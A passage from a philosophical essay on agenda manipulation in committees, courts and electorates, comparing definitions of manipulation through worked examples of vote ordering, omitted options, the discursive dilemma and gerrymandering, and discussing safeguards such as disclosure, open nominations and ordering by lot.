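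None of the chairs offers a bad reason or needs to create a faulty state of mind. Mills deliberately excludes their tactics by distinguishing changes to the external features of a choice from changes to its internal features, and reserving "manipulation" for some cases of the second kind. The word "directly" in Barnhill's definition also seems to exclude them. Noggle concedes that someone who defines manipulation in terms of bad reasons can at most condemn attempts to camouflage such tactics.

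Noggle's 1996 definition could, however, count selecting issues as manipulative, even though it does not count selecting options. He thinks a person's attention can also fall short of an ideal, if they focus too much on things that matter less. The chair who spends an hour on the cost of a road and no time on its noise may be trying to make voter 2 do this.

In a 2025 book, Noggle argues that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty state of mind or an *akratic* choice, meaning one made against the person's better judgement. The silent chair might be relying on a mistake if Ben cares mainly about the final result. But the omitting chair induces no mistake, because with only X and Y on the ballot and no way to add M, the supporters of X can do nothing better than vote for X. Noggle's account therefore has the awkward implication that a chair can avoid manipulating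 people by leaving them no better option to overlook.

### Pressure

Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Joel Feinberg placed it on a "spectrum of force" that runs from compulsion to simple requests. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to protect their relationship, without being convinced that it is the best choice.

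None of the three chairs makes members worse off for voting one way, so this approach doesn't cover them. This is a weak objection to the approach, since most of its defenders claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

The official who proposes a budget of 7.9 million is a harder case. The median voter accepts it because rejection would leave a budget of zero, which looks like giving in to pressure. The official would be applying that pressure herself if she had arranged the zero fallback to get her proposal accepted. If the law already set the fallback at zero, she has only taken advantage of it.

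The table gives the verdicts for all these definitions.

| Definition | Open chair | Silent chair | Omitting chair | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raz | No | No | No | Damage to reasoning |
| Renzo | No | Perhaps | No | Whether Ben failed to act on his reasons |
| Gorin | Yes | Yes | Yes | The chair's motive |
| Ware | No | Yes | Yes, if members don't see the effect | Restriction that members don't understand |
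| Susser and colleagues | No | Yes | Perhaps | Concealment |
| Bělohrad, Whitfield | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Concealed intentions |
| Goodin | No | Doubtful | Only if she also deceives | Deception and the putative will |
| Mills, Barnhill, Noggle | No | Only for any disguise | Only for any disguise | Bad reasons or faulty states of mind |
| Pressure | No | No | No | A cost for voting one way |

### Honest reasons and hypothetical disclosure

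Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea (2024) designed their account of manipulation for politics and public policy, and it covers undisclosed steering. They first argue that influence that works by giving people reasons is not manipulative if and only if it meets two conditions.

- *Suitable Reasons*: the influencer must think that the reasons she offers really support the conclusion. They needn't be true or decide the matter for her. A teetotaller can recommend beer from a local brewery over beer from a large manufacturer if she thinks that being local is a good reason to prefer it.
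- *Testimonial Honesty*: the influencer must intend to give relevant and truthful information, and must not hide information that bears on her intentions. An honest mistake doesn't break this condition. Someone who sells junk food as nutritious, knowing that it isn't, does break it.

These conditions are less demanding than those Dowding proposed in 2016. The earlier conditions required both people to accept the conclusion for the same reasons, and required the persuader to seek truth or agreement with the other person, which political speakers often don't do.

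Someone who rearranges options usually offers no reasons. Dowding and Oprea argue that this breaks Testimonial Honesty, because a person who discloses no reasons can't be intending to provide relevant information about them. They conclude that undisclosed situational influence is generally manipulative, though sometimes only mildly. Disclosure can change this. For example, Singapore writes to citizens and permanent residents over 21 about the rule that makes them organ donors unless they opt out, and Dowding and Oprea see no manipulation if the officials also endorse the reasons they give.

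They use a *hypothetical disclosure test* to judge how manipulative an undisclosed arrangement is. They ask what the influencer would say if she were honest about her reasons, and how far those reasons are from ones she finds acceptable. Since nobody can measure this distance precisely, they use her likely embarrassment as a rough guide. A cafeteria manager could comfortably say that he puts healthy food at eye level to encourage people to eat it. A supermarket manager might be less comfortable saying that eye-level space goes to the highest bidders.

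Dowding and Oprea apply their account to gerrymandering and to a legislative chair who postpones a vote she expects to lose. The silent chair would have to say something like, "I want A to win. I asked each of you how you rank the options and found that A wins only if it comes last, so I put it last." The omitting chair would have to say, "I want Y to win. Three of you prefer M to Y, so I have not let you vote on M."

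The open chair meets Testimonial Honesty because she has made her disclosure. She meets Suitable Reasons only if she thinks her own wish for A is a suitable reason for choosing the order. If she believes that chairs may use the agenda for their own ends, she meets this condition too and manipulates nobody. But if she would object to a rival doing the same, it is doubtful that she finds the reason suitable.

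One objection is that the test favours the shameless. A chair who thinks politics is a game could read out either statement without embarrassment, while a more scrupulous chair might be deeply embarrassed to admit she had moved an item up the agenda to catch a train. Dowding and Oprea themselves criticise a similar rule, the *publicity principle*, under which governments may use only policies they could and would defend in public. They cite the complaint that some governments seem comfortable defending very manipulative policies.

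The best reply is that embarrassment is only a shortcut, and that Dowding and Oprea also ask whether the targets would feel manipulated if they heard the disclosure. They expect people to feel manipulated when they disagree with the influencer's reasons. Ben probably would, however calmly the silent chair explained herself. This second part of the test helps with the shameless chair, but it raises two problems. Ann got her first choice and might not mind, so the same act could seem manipulative to one member and not to another. The test also now depends partly on the members' reactions, although Dowding and Oprea hold that the influencer's intentions determine whether an act is manipulation.

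Another problem is that disclosure helps voters less than it helps shoppers. Dowding and Oprea say people who know what a nudge is meant to do can reject it. A customer who learns why the salad is at eye level can still choose the cake, but supporters of X who learn why M is missing cannot vote for M.

Dowding and Oprea's discussion of social media suggests that this matters. They describe a Twitter user who knows that an algorithm promotes posts chosen to provoke her. Knowing this does not make her feel less manipulated, because she disagrees with the reasons behind the algorithm and cannot override its effect. The five committee members could feel the same way if the omitting chair told them everything. In that case, honesty would not clear the chair, and the objection would be to her control over the ballot.

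### A trick, a trap or a power grab

Noggle compares situational manipulation to a trap, which closes options. This fits the chair who omits an option well. It fits the order of votes less well, because the silent chair lets every option reach a vote but prevents a direct comparison between C and A.

The comparison suggests one reason people call such tactics manipulative. People usually disguise their traps with tricks, so Noggle thinks we may be mistaking our reaction to the disguise for a reaction to the tactic. If so, the chair who acts openly is not manipulating anyone, and she seems manipulative only because she resembles chairs who hide what they are doing.

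Noggle also considers whether situational manipulation is a separate phenomenon that only shares a name with the psychological kind. It may be "a sort of power grab", in which someone gains or uses power illegitimately by exploiting rules that had a different purpose. Setting an agenda and drawing electoral boundaries, for example, may be meant only as administrative tasks. A chair who broke the rules by declaring A the winner without a vote would also be seizing power, but few people would call that manipulation.

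On this view, the open and silent chairs get the same verdict because both use the same power for the same purpose. That verdict depends on the committee's rules rather than on what happens in the members' minds. If the committee lets the chair arrange votes only so that meetings run smoothly, all three chairs have taken power that nobody gave them. If it elected her to lead and gave her control of the agenda for that purpose, perhaps none of them has. The idea of a power grab explains why someone might object to the open chair, but it is incomplete without an account of which uses of the agenda are legitimate.

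*The Ethics of Manipulation* also questions how clearly manipulating people differs from manipulating situations. If Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya unless she does as he wants, he changes her situation, since she can no longer refuse and keep the friendship. Yet he seems to tamper with her mind at least as directly as Iago tampers with Othello's by dropping a handkerchief where it will mislead him. The entry concludes that philosophers still need to explain what the difference is and whether it matters morally. The open chair, at least, is easy to classify, because she changes the situation without threatening or misleading anyone.

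### Doing without a strict definition

Cohen doubts that any definition can cover everything people call manipulation. In *Manipulation* (Cohen, 2025), the third chapter of his book, he instead proposes ten criteria, none of which is necessary. The more of them an act meets, the closer it is to a typical case. He says his subject is influence on other people's psychology, yet his list of its forms includes "changing availability of options", which is what a chair who omits an option does.

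Two criteria concern the kind and strength of the manipulator's intention. The others are lack of transparency, the effect on the target, getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerability, bypassing or subverting rational control, acting for one's own sake, using the target to advance a larger plan, and influencing people when they have little reason to expect it.

All three chairs act for their own sake, arguably use members as pawns, and leave someone with a last choice. The silent and omitting chairs also lack transparency. But none of them exploits a psychological vulnerability or bypasses anyone's reason. They therefore fall between typical manipulation and ordinary influence, with the open chair furthest from typical manipulation. This may be why people disagree about them.

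By the criterion about expectations, two chairs who behave identically can also differ in how close they come to typical manipulation. Legislators expect a presiding officer from another party to use the agenda against them, whereas neighbours on a village committee probably assume that the order of votes means nothing. Silently choosing the order is therefore closer to typical manipulation in the village than in the legislature. Calling it manipulation would not show that it was wrong if, as Cohen argues in *On Manipulation in Politics* (Cohen, 2025), some political manipulation is not wrong.

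In a 2025 book, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the ordinary concept of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports that he proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough to identify the forms that governments should regulate. He applies this right to "sludge", among other things, meaning deliberate efforts to discourage people from doing something by making it harder than it needs to be. Sludge resembles agenda control in that both change people's circumstances. The omitting chair could use sludge by letting members add M to the ballot only if they submitted three forms a month before the meeting.

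## Can a group be manipulated when none of its members is?

Most definitions of manipulation written for individuals don't cover the chair who leaves M off the ballot, because she doesn't affect any member's reasoning. But the committee itself chooses Y, although three of its five members prefer M. If a committee can have preferences or judgements of its own, a chair might manipulate the committee without manipulating any of its members.

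### Whitfield's account

Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, distinguishes manipulating an individual from manipulating "nonindividual agents like committees, institutions and states". Some of his opening cases involve ordinary deception, such as falsely telling minority voters by phone that their polling place has closed. Others resemble heresthetic: a legislator breaks up an alliance between two colleagues so that each will need him as a partner, a voter misstates her ranking of the candidates to get a better result, and a committee draws an electoral map that concentrates the opposition's supporters in fewer districts. Whitfield argues that all these cases are one kind of interference. His account is "non-moralized", so calling an act manipulation leaves open whether it was wrong.

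On his definition, which Noggle quotes, the manipulator intentionally tries to make another agent will, prefer, intend or do something other than what she thinks that agent wills, prefers or intends. She must also use methods that obscure her intentions towards the agent and let her deny them. A failed attempt still counts as manipulation.

Suppose the committee is the agent being manipulated. The omitting chair presumably believes the committee prefers M to Y, and she tries to make it choose Y. If she can pass the omission off as an effort to keep the ballot short, her act fits the definition. The silent chair's act fits less easily, because in a majority cycle it is unclear what she could believe the committee prefers.

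The condition about deniable intentions excludes anyone who acts openly, so it faces Noggle's objection that an open gerrymander exploits the rules just as a disguised one does. Noggle also notes that Whitfield sometimes asks only for "plausible deniability", which he says raises the questions of who has to find the denial plausible and how plausible it has to be. For example, a map-maker might tell her party that she drew the map to win seats and tell reporters that she followed county lines. *Voter Manipulation in the Cybernetic Age* (Olierhoek, 2021), a student thesis, weakens the condition further and requires only that the manipulator's intent not be apparent to the target. This covers map-makers who keep quiet without preparing a denial, but it still excludes those who announce what they are doing.

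Whitfield could accept that an open gerrymander isn't manipulation. Since his account is non-moralized, he could add that it may be just as bad as a disguised one. He could also point out that voters who know the map-maker's aim can more easily challenge the map. This would explain why concealment matters, but Noggle's objection would remain, because the open and disguised maps take the same seats from the same party.

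### Three judges and two questions

Groups also have to decide what is true, and their answer can depend on which questions they consider. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. He is legally liable only if the contract was valid (*p*) and he did what it forbade (*q*).

| | *p*: the contract was valid | *q*: he did what it forbade | *p* and *q*: he is liable |
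|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. A presiding judge who wants to hold the defendant liable can have the court vote on *p* and *q* and let the verdict follow. If she wants to clear him, she can have it vote only on the verdict. Both procedures are defensible, and all three judges can answer truthfully under either.

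The order of votes also matters if earlier decisions bind later ones. If the court votes on liability first, it finds no liability. If it then accepts *p*, it has to reject *q* to stay consistent, although two of the three judges accept *q*.

Dietrich (2013), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, describes a central bank board that plans to vote on whether prices will rise. The chair knows that two of its three members think they won't. He replaces that question with two others, whether the economy will grow and whether growth would bring inflation. One member says yes to both. Another expects no growth but agrees that growth would bring inflation, and the third expects growth without inflation. Both propositions pass two to one, and together they imply that prices will rise. Dietrich leaves open whether the chair sincerely believes this conclusion or only wants the bank to raise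 interest rates.

### What a group needs in order to be a victim

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right. Such a group forms judgements about the world and aims for changing it, and its organisation lets it act on them with reasonable consistency. A crowd at a bus stop has no judgement of its own, so nobody can manipulate its judgement.

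The discursive dilemma helps explain why those judgements might belong to the group rather than its members. The three majority answers contradict each other, so to be consistent the court has to reject *p*, reject *q* or hold the defendant liable, and each of these goes against a majority of its judges. Counting the judges' answers to a question therefore isn't enough to work out the court's judgement on it, which also depends on how the court deals with contradictions. For example, the judges might take a provisional vote on every question and then discuss which answer to give up.

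A group that works like this has something comparable to reasoning, and a chair can impair it even when every member reasons well. The central bank's chair arguably does this by removing the question about prices. The board then never discovers that its majority view on inflation conflicts with its other two answers, so it never decides which of the three to give up. If Raz's view of manipulation also applies to group agents, this chair manipulates the board.

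But the same view still doesn't cover the chair who leaves out M, because she reduces the committee's options without making it less able to choose among the rest. Treating a group as an agent therefore extends definitions based on reasoning to some choices of questions, but it helps less with omitted options.

Strategic voting makes it harder to credit a group with judgements of its own. Suppose the court votes on *p* and *q*, and Judge 2 accepts *p* but votes against it because she wants to clear the defendant. The court then finds the contract invalid, although only Judge 3 believes this. Critics of group agency argue that we can explain such a finding only by what individual members were trying to achieve. Someone who accepts Whitfield's example of the insincere voter could say instead that the court does have judgements of its own, and that Judge 2 has manipulated them.

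### When agenda manipulation can be ruled out

Dietrich asks when a group can protect its judgements by combining members' answers in a way that makes the choice of questions harmless. He assumes that members' opinions don't depend on which questions the chair asks and that the group must answer every question consistently. He defines three kinds of protection.

- *Basic*: a change of agenda never reverses the group's answer to a question that is on both agendas.
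- *Full*: a change of agenda never reverses an implied answer either, such as the verdict of liability that follows when the court votes only on *p* and *q*.
- *Focal*: a change of agenda never reverses an answer, stated or implied, that every member accepts.

When an agenda contains more than one issue, a group that wants to listen to more than one member cannot be fully protected against manipulation. A theorem that Dietrich proved in 2006 implies that a rule gives full protection only if it always adopts the same member's answers or gives the same answers whatever the members think.

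For basic protection, the group must settle each question using only members' answers to that question. Majority voting does this but can produce contradictions, and Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) explain that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. How serious it is depends on the logical connections between the questions. In 2007 Dietrich and List proved that, when the connections are dense enough, any consistent rule of this kind that respects unanimity makes one member a dictator. The connections are dense enough when a group ranks three or more options by comparing them in pairs, and in that case the theorem reduces to a well-known result by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

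The court's three questions are less densely connected, so the court can have basic protection without a dictator. Suppose it answers yes to a question when all its judges do, and otherwise no. It then accepts "*p* and *q*" exactly when it accepts both *p* and *q*, so its answers never conflict. With the three judges in the table, it rejects *p*, *q* and liability. The presiding judge can't reverse any of these answers by dropping one of the other questions.

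But she can ask whether *at least one* of *p* and *q* is true. All three judges think so, and the court says yes. If she asks about *p* and *q* separately, the court rejects both, which implies that neither is true. Her choice of questions can therefore lead the court to contradict a view that every judge holds, so the unanimity rule lacks focal protection.

Dietrich proves that a rule with both basic and focal protection must be a dictatorship on almost every agenda, provided the group adopts its members' answers whenever they agree on everything. The exceptions are agendas with at most two issues and *nested* agendas, on which each proposition implies the next. A board's agenda is nested if, for example, it votes on whether prices will rise by at most 2, at most 3 and at most 4 per cent. Each member's answer changes from no to yes somewhere on this scale, or stays the same throughout, so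 majority voting gives the answers of the member in the middle. A two-issue agenda is no longer an exception if the chair could have set a larger agenda that contains it and isn't nested.

Dietrich's theorems are about whether a chair could change a group's answer by choosing different questions, not how often chairs do so. Almost any acceptable rule leaves such opportunities, so the fact that different questions would have led to a different answer isn't enough to show that someone manipulated the group. We also need to know which answer, if any, was the group's own.

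### Is there a group will to bend?

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker argued that voting can't reveal a will of the people. Reasonable procedures can select different winners from the same preferences, so the result depends on the procedure as well as the voters. If so, a chair who picks a procedure isn't distorting the group's will, because there is none. Noggle reports that Riker used similar reasoning in 1986 to defend the flying club's chairperson, citing "the absence of a general equilibrium of preferences" and saying that the chairperson "could not have constructed an outcome-neutral agenda".

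This argument is strong in the case of Ann, Ben and Cal. A majority prefers C to the silent chair's choice, A, but if she had arranged for C to win, a majority would have preferred B. The three rankings are symmetric, so nothing in them favours any option. Anyone who says that the chair distorted what the committee wanted therefore has no good answer to the question of what it wanted instead.

Even in a cycle, though, a group can prefer one option to another. Dina, Eli and Fay have no Condorcet winner, but all three prefer Q to R. A chair who leads them to R goes against a preference they all share, and the lack of a single favourite does not excuse that.

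The argument is much weaker in the case of the chair who leaves out M, since M would have beaten each option on the ballot head-to-head. Riker could point out that different procedures give different results here too. If the committee voted on all three options and then held a run-off between the top two, X and Y would get two votes each and M one. M would drop out, and Y would win the run-off, as the chair wants.

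But this run-off never compares M with Y, so it gives no reason to think that the committee prefers Y. Three of the five members prefer M to Y whatever procedure the committee uses. The imaginary flying club likewise had a Condorcet winner, even though its result depended on the order of the questions. So a disagreement between procedures doesn't by itself show that a group has no preference. Someone who rejects majority comparisons could still deny that M is what the group wants, but they would need another argument.

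The three judges fall between these cases. A majority opposes liability, but majorities accept both findings that together establish it. A presiding judge who has them vote on *p* and *q* bends the court's will if that will is the majority's view of the verdict. If it is instead whatever follows from the court's findings, she bends it by having them vote only on the verdict. We can't tell from the table of their opinions which description is right.

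### Other baselines

Goodin's baseline for individuals is what the target would have chosen without interference. This baseline is hard to apply to a committee, because a committee can't choose without an agenda.

A group's own accepted rules are another baseline for judging whether someone has changed its decision. Suppose a court has always voted on each legal issue and let the verdict follow. If the presiding judge has it vote only on the verdict, because she wants to clear this defendant, she has changed the result its usual practice would have produced. If the court has always voted only on verdicts, she changes the result by having it vote on each issue instead. We can say this in either case without deciding which procedure reveals the court's true will. If she switches procedures from case to case, we may be able to see from her record that she always picks the one that helps the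 side she favours.

This baseline fails when the rules let the chair decide. The silent chair followed the committee's rules, and so would a chair who arranged for B to win. If the committee gave its chair this power only to keep meetings orderly, a suitable comparison is a chair who ignores what she knows about the members' rankings and draws one of the three orders by lot. If the members vote sincerely, A, B and C then each have a one in three chance of winning. The silent chair makes A certain to win, so we can measure her influence even though there is no group will. If the members elected her to get her preferred policies adopted, the lottery is the wrong comparison, because they wanted her to use what she knew.

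The chair who omits M is harder to defend if the rules entitle members to a vote on any option one of them wants. M would have been certain to win with pairwise votes, and she made its victory impossible. A baseline can rule out some choices without identifying a single right one. Noggle makes a similar point about electoral maps, arguing that the lack of a uniquely correct map doesn't make all maps equally legitimate.

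### Members who lose control

All these baselines concern the group's decision. A rival answer is that the victims are the members, who lose some control over the decision even though nobody has interfered with their reasoning. On Noggle's similar account, situational manipulation doesn't undermine people's autonomy while they are forming a will, but it can limit their ability to pursue it by closing off options they might have chosen.

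The earlier example of five Blue and four Red voters in three districts shows this loss. A voter is *decisive* if she could change who wins her district by changing only her own vote. Four Blue voters and two Red voters are decisive under the map that gives Blue two seats, while all four Red voters and no Blue voters are decisive under the map that gives Red two seats. These numbers stay the same even if the map-maker announces her plan publicly, so this answer avoids Noggle's objection to Whitfield.

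The measure has to take account of how people actually vote. The map-maker used that knowledge to choose the map, so it makes sense to use it when judging her choice. If we instead assumed that every pattern of votes was equally likely, each voter would have the same chance of being decisive under both maps, since every district has three voters, and the map-maker could claim to have treated everyone equally.

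On this view, people can lose control and still like the result. The two members who favour Y gain when the chair leaves out M, but they, like the supporters of X, lose their say on whether the committee should choose M.

The view also avoids the question of whether groups have wills. Ann, Ben and Cal have no collective favourite, but each may have expected the result to depend on the members' votes and an arbitrary order. But the silent chair uses their votes to produce the result she picked. If she had wanted B or C, the same three people with the same rankings would have chosen it.

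But a person can lose control without being manipulated. If a committee openly took away Cal's vote, he would lose more control than the silent chair takes from him, yet most people would call that exclusion rather than manipulation. Members may also have willingly given the chair power over the agenda, in which case the chair hasn't taken it from them. This answer therefore identifies who has a complaint, but we still need to know how the chair gained control and what the members had agreed to.

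### Boards, courts and the public

An electorate votes, but unlike a board or court, it has no meeting at which members can notice that their collective answers conflict and decide which to give up. On List and Pettit's theory, it is therefore unlikely to count as a group agent. The state it helps to govern is a better candidate, and Whitfield includes states among the agents that people can manipulate. If only group agents can be manipulated as groups, someone who gerrymanders a country might manipulate its legislature or state, but not its voters as a body.

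Pham, Rubel and Castro argue in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy* that even a loosely organised public can be manipulated. On their account, someone aims to manipulate a group when he uses a tactic to make it do something without caring whether the tactic reveals reasons for the group to do it. In what they call *emergent manipulation*, the effect on the group can't be reduced to the manipulation of its members and doesn't depend on which individuals respond.

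Pham and colleagues' main example is the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago. The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica promoted "Do So!", an existing protest movement, to make young people apathetic about voting. Its former chief executive, Alexander Nix, said the firm expected young Afro-Caribbeans to stay at home and young Indo-Caribbeans to vote as their parents told them. He claimed this moved the result by about 6 per cent, enough to win a close election for the firm's client. Pham and colleagues note that Nix was known for exaggerating and that it is unclear how well such campaigns work. They argue that the campaign needed to change the behaviour of only a few people and need not have undermined anyone's autonomy.

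The case isn't a clear example of reasoning left intact, because the firm paid for graffiti that seemed to come from young people themselves, and those who saw it may have been wrong about who was behind it. It is also hard to say which group the firm manipulated. Pham and colleagues say the campaign disregarded young voters' interest in voting, but young people supported opposing parties, and those who favoured the firm's client gained from the others' low turnout.

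Pham and colleagues have a clearer example of how a group can fail without any member's reasoning failing. They imagine an assembly whose members all want to build, say, a park or a clinic and would all do their part. Vague rumours about free-riders make each member doubt the others, so they reasonably vote the plan down, and the assembly fails to carry out an aim they all share. Pham and colleagues call this collective alienation, and they allow that one can describe it without treating the assembly as a being with moral status of its own. But somebody who spread such rumours on purpose would still be influencing what individuals believe, which the chairs don't need to do when they set agendas.

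The answer based on members' control applies more easily to a public. A map-maker can reduce voters' influence over who represents them even if the voters don't share a will or reason together. Each voter may lose very little influence, which helps explain why the loss can be harder for a public to notice than for a committee.

For a court, the same answer leaves out the defendant. Judges don't hold their votes for their own benefit, so the defendant has a stronger complaint than a judge who loses influence over the verdict. He is entitled to a decision that the court reached by its proper procedure. If the presiding judge chose the questions to get the verdict she wanted, the defendant can object that the *court's* judgement was distorted, even if all three judges are content with how they voted.

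## When is it wrong to steer a group in this way, and what protects against it?

Riker thought the flying club's chair did nothing wrong. Every agenda divides up the several hundred possible fleets in a way that favours some of them, so the chair had to favour somebody's preferences, and Riker saw no reason why they should not be his own. In a passage that Noggle quotes, he asked, "Is it not an odd standard to require a man to act against himself?"

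But a chair can choose an agenda without considering whether it favours her or her opponents, even though no agenda is neutral in its effects. She can draw the order by lot, reuse last year's order, or ask a colleague with no stake in the result to set it. If she draws lots and Ann, Ben and Cal vote sincerely, the option she favours has the same one in three chance as each of the others, so she hasn't acted against herself.

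*The Ethics of Manipulation* argues against a similar defence of nudges, which is that a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so he may as well choose the salad. The entry gives the counterexample of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't make this bump legitimate. The entry cites similar arguments by Douglass (2022) and Renzo (2025).

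The case shows that a person can't justify choosing an effect that suits him just because some effect was unavoidable, but it doesn't show that the flying club's chair acted wrongly. Nobody had given Jones the job of deciding who gets bumped, whereas somebody had to set the club's agenda, and the other members may have been content for the chair to set it as he liked. To judge the chair, we need to know what his position entitled him to do.

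Riker also applied his defence to gerrymandering, on the grounds that no map is uniquely correct. Noggle replies that a map that disenfranchises a group of voters is still less legitimate than one that makes their representation more proportional to their numbers. In the earlier example, five of the nine voters (56 per cent) supported Blue. Many maps would give Blue two of the three seats, and none of them is uniquely correct, but all of them match the votes better than a map that gives Blue only one seat.

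Riker's question raises a problem of consistency, because ordinary members may vote strategically to pursue their own preferences. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees's 2008 article "In Praise of Manipulation" defends this practice. The best reason to hold the chair to a stricter standard is that she has a power ordinary members lack. When Ann votes for B to stop C, she uses the one vote that every member has, and Ben and Cal can respond in kind, but they can't respond to the chair by setting an agenda of their own.

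### Four chairs and one result

We can find out what might be wrong with steering a group by comparing four chairs who reach the same result. The silent chair and the open chair both put A last so that it would win, but only the open chair explained why. The other two chairs use the same order, and Ann, Ben and Cal again vote sincerely.

- The *elected chair* stood for the post on a promise to use the agenda to get A adopted. Her only rival promised B, and she won with the votes of Ann and Cal.
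- The *lottery chair* drew one of the three possible orders by lot and happened to draw this one.

Ben gets his last choice under all four chairs, but few people would blame the lottery chair. The wrong must therefore lie in how a chair produced the result, rather than in the result itself. Noggle wrote in 2021 that little work had been done on whether any moral concern applies to every form of heresthetic. The table tests four candidates for such a concern.

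| Possible wrong | Silent chair | Open chair | Elected chair | Lottery chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Closing off options | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Using an administrative role as a source of power | Yes, if the role is administrative | Yes, if the role is administrative | No | No |
| Unchecked control | Yes | Yes, though Ben can respond | Only if members can't overrule or remove her | Only if she was free not to draw lots |

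*Concealment* explains why the silent chair seems worse than the open one. It also harms Ben, who could have voted for C in the first round and got his second choice if he had heard the open chair's explanation. But anyone who still objects to the open chair must be objecting to something other than concealment.

*Closing off options* doesn't explain why we judge the four chairs differently, because they all prevent the same direct vote between C and A. It is more useful for judging the chair who left M off the ballot. Suppose she had picked two of X, M and Y by lot, and M had been left out. The three members who prefer M to Y would still have a complaint, because she could have kept all three options by adding one more vote, and the committee could then have chosen M. So a chair can wrong members by closing off an option, even impartially, at least when she could easily have kept it open.

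*Using an administrative role as a source of power* explains why someone might object to the open chair but not to the elected one. If the committee gave its chair control of the agenda only to keep meetings orderly, the open chair is using it for something else, and announcing this doesn't give her permission. The elected chair asked for permission and got it. But her election doesn't show what the group wanted, because a third candidate who promised C would have beaten her with the votes of Ben and Cal. The majority cycle among the options reappears among the candidates. Ben knew the terms of the election and lost, so he has the same complaint as anyone outvoted in an election.

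Philip Pettit's theory of freedom is about *unchecked control*. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that one person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces him to respect the other's interests and opinions. He counted fixing an agenda as one way of interfering. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. The lottery chair may be like the kind master. She had no control over the result if the committee's rules required her to draw lots, but if she drew them because she thought it fair, the members were lucky to have a fair-minded chair.

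The last two wrongs can occur separately. Suppose a club's founder wrote rules that let the chair use the agenda however she likes, and the members can neither remove her nor change the rules. She doesn't exceed her role when she steers the club towards A, so anyone who objects is objecting to her unchecked control. Suppose instead that the chair's role is purely administrative and any two members can overturn the agenda order she proposes. If she chooses an order so that A will win, she misuses her role, even though she has little control over the members.

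The idea of domination applies to the power a chair holds as much as to how she uses it. Under this idea, the arrangement can be objectionable even when the chair behaves well, so it doesn't help much in judging how much to blame a particular chair. It is more useful for designing rules, because a committee can't rely on always having a scrupulous chair.

Some philosophers defend manipulative nudges on the grounds that their benefits can outweigh the moral reason against manipulation. A chair could make a similar defense if she discovered that the planned order would lead Dina, Eli and Fay to R and quietly substituted one that led to Q, which all three prefer to R. The benefit might justify changing the order, but it is harder to see how it would justify doing so quietly, because she could have told the members, who would all have had reason to agree.

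### When explaining the procedure doesn't help

Andrew Sabl doubts that disclosure solves the problem of concealment in practice. As Noggle reports, Sabl accepts that heresthetic may not be immoral in the abstract, but he argues that it often comes with "heresthetic overload", in which politicians overwhelm outsiders with procedural detail. Politicians can do this more easily with procedure than with policy because procedure is more complex and arcane. Sabl concludes that knowledge of political manoeuvring is "inherently an insiders' game".

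The number of possible agendas illustrates his point. Three options can go through an amendment agenda in three orders, four options in 12, and ten options in more than 1.8 million. Suppose Ben is a legislator, and one of his constituents sees in the voting record that he voted for B twice and that B lost to A. To discover that he could have stopped A by voting for C, she would have to know how Ann and Cal ranked the options and work through a vote that never took place. Since her own vote will rarely decide an election, she has little reason to make the effort.

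One response is to require a chair to disclose the effect of her choice as well as the rules she followed. The disclosure can be as short as "Whichever of A, B and C we vote on last will win." The chair has no incentive to be this clear, but her opponents do, and outsiders can learn a good deal from insiders who want different things. This safeguard fails when the insiders share an interest. For example, two parties that agree on an electoral map to protect all their sitting members may both prefer to leave the public confused.

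Disclosure is therefore most useful to people who can understand it and act on it before the vote. Ben can do both. The supporters of X can understand why M is missing from the ballot, but they can't vote for it. Voters outside a legislature may be unable to understand the disclosure or act on it. These people need rules that limit the agenda setter even when they don't know what she is doing.

### Open nominations and amendments

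If any member can add an option or amend a proposal, a chair can't get Y by leaving out M, and an official can't make residents choose between a budget of 7.9 million and nothing. This takes time, because the group has to consider what members propose, so many groups require a proposal to have a minimum number of supporters.

Such a threshold tends to exclude compromises. In the committee of five, only one member ranks M first. If a nomination needs two signatures, M will reach the ballot only if a supporter of X or Y signs for an option that isn't his favourite. The supporters of X have good reason to sign, because having M on the ballot would keep Y from winning, but they have to realise this before nominations close.

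Members can also exploit the right to propose. Legislators can use it to attach a wrecking amendment to a bill they want to defeat. If the group counts only first choices, people can nominate near-copies of a rival option to split its support. Open nomination is much safer when the group compares options in pairs, because a near-copy then takes no votes from the original when the original is compared with other options.

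### A published list of exclusions

A chair who must publish every option she excludes, with her reasons, can't drop one unnoticed. This helps most when many people submit proposals and no member has seen them all. It does little for the committee of five, who already know that M exists. The chair could truthfully say that M has fewer first choices than its rivals, and that might convince the supporters of X. Publication protects them only if they can also restore an excluded option to the ballot.

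In the flying club's case, a complete list of exclusions would have been far too long to use, because discussions before the meeting had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. The chair would have had to group the exclusions, for example by ruling out all fleets above a certain price, and choosing the groups would have given her a new way to influence the result. A chair can also hide an important exclusion among hundreds of trivial ones, which is a form of Sabl's overload.

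If a group agrees on the grounds for excluding proposals before anyone submits one, the chair will find it harder to invent a convenient reason for an exclusion. Members can then check whether the chair applied the agreed grounds consistently, which is easier than judging whether each reason is sincere.

### Order by lot

Drawing the order by lot stops a chair from choosing the order that favours her. This works even if nobody knows the members' rankings or understands the effect of each order. The draw has to be public, because a chair who draws in private can redraw until she likes the result.

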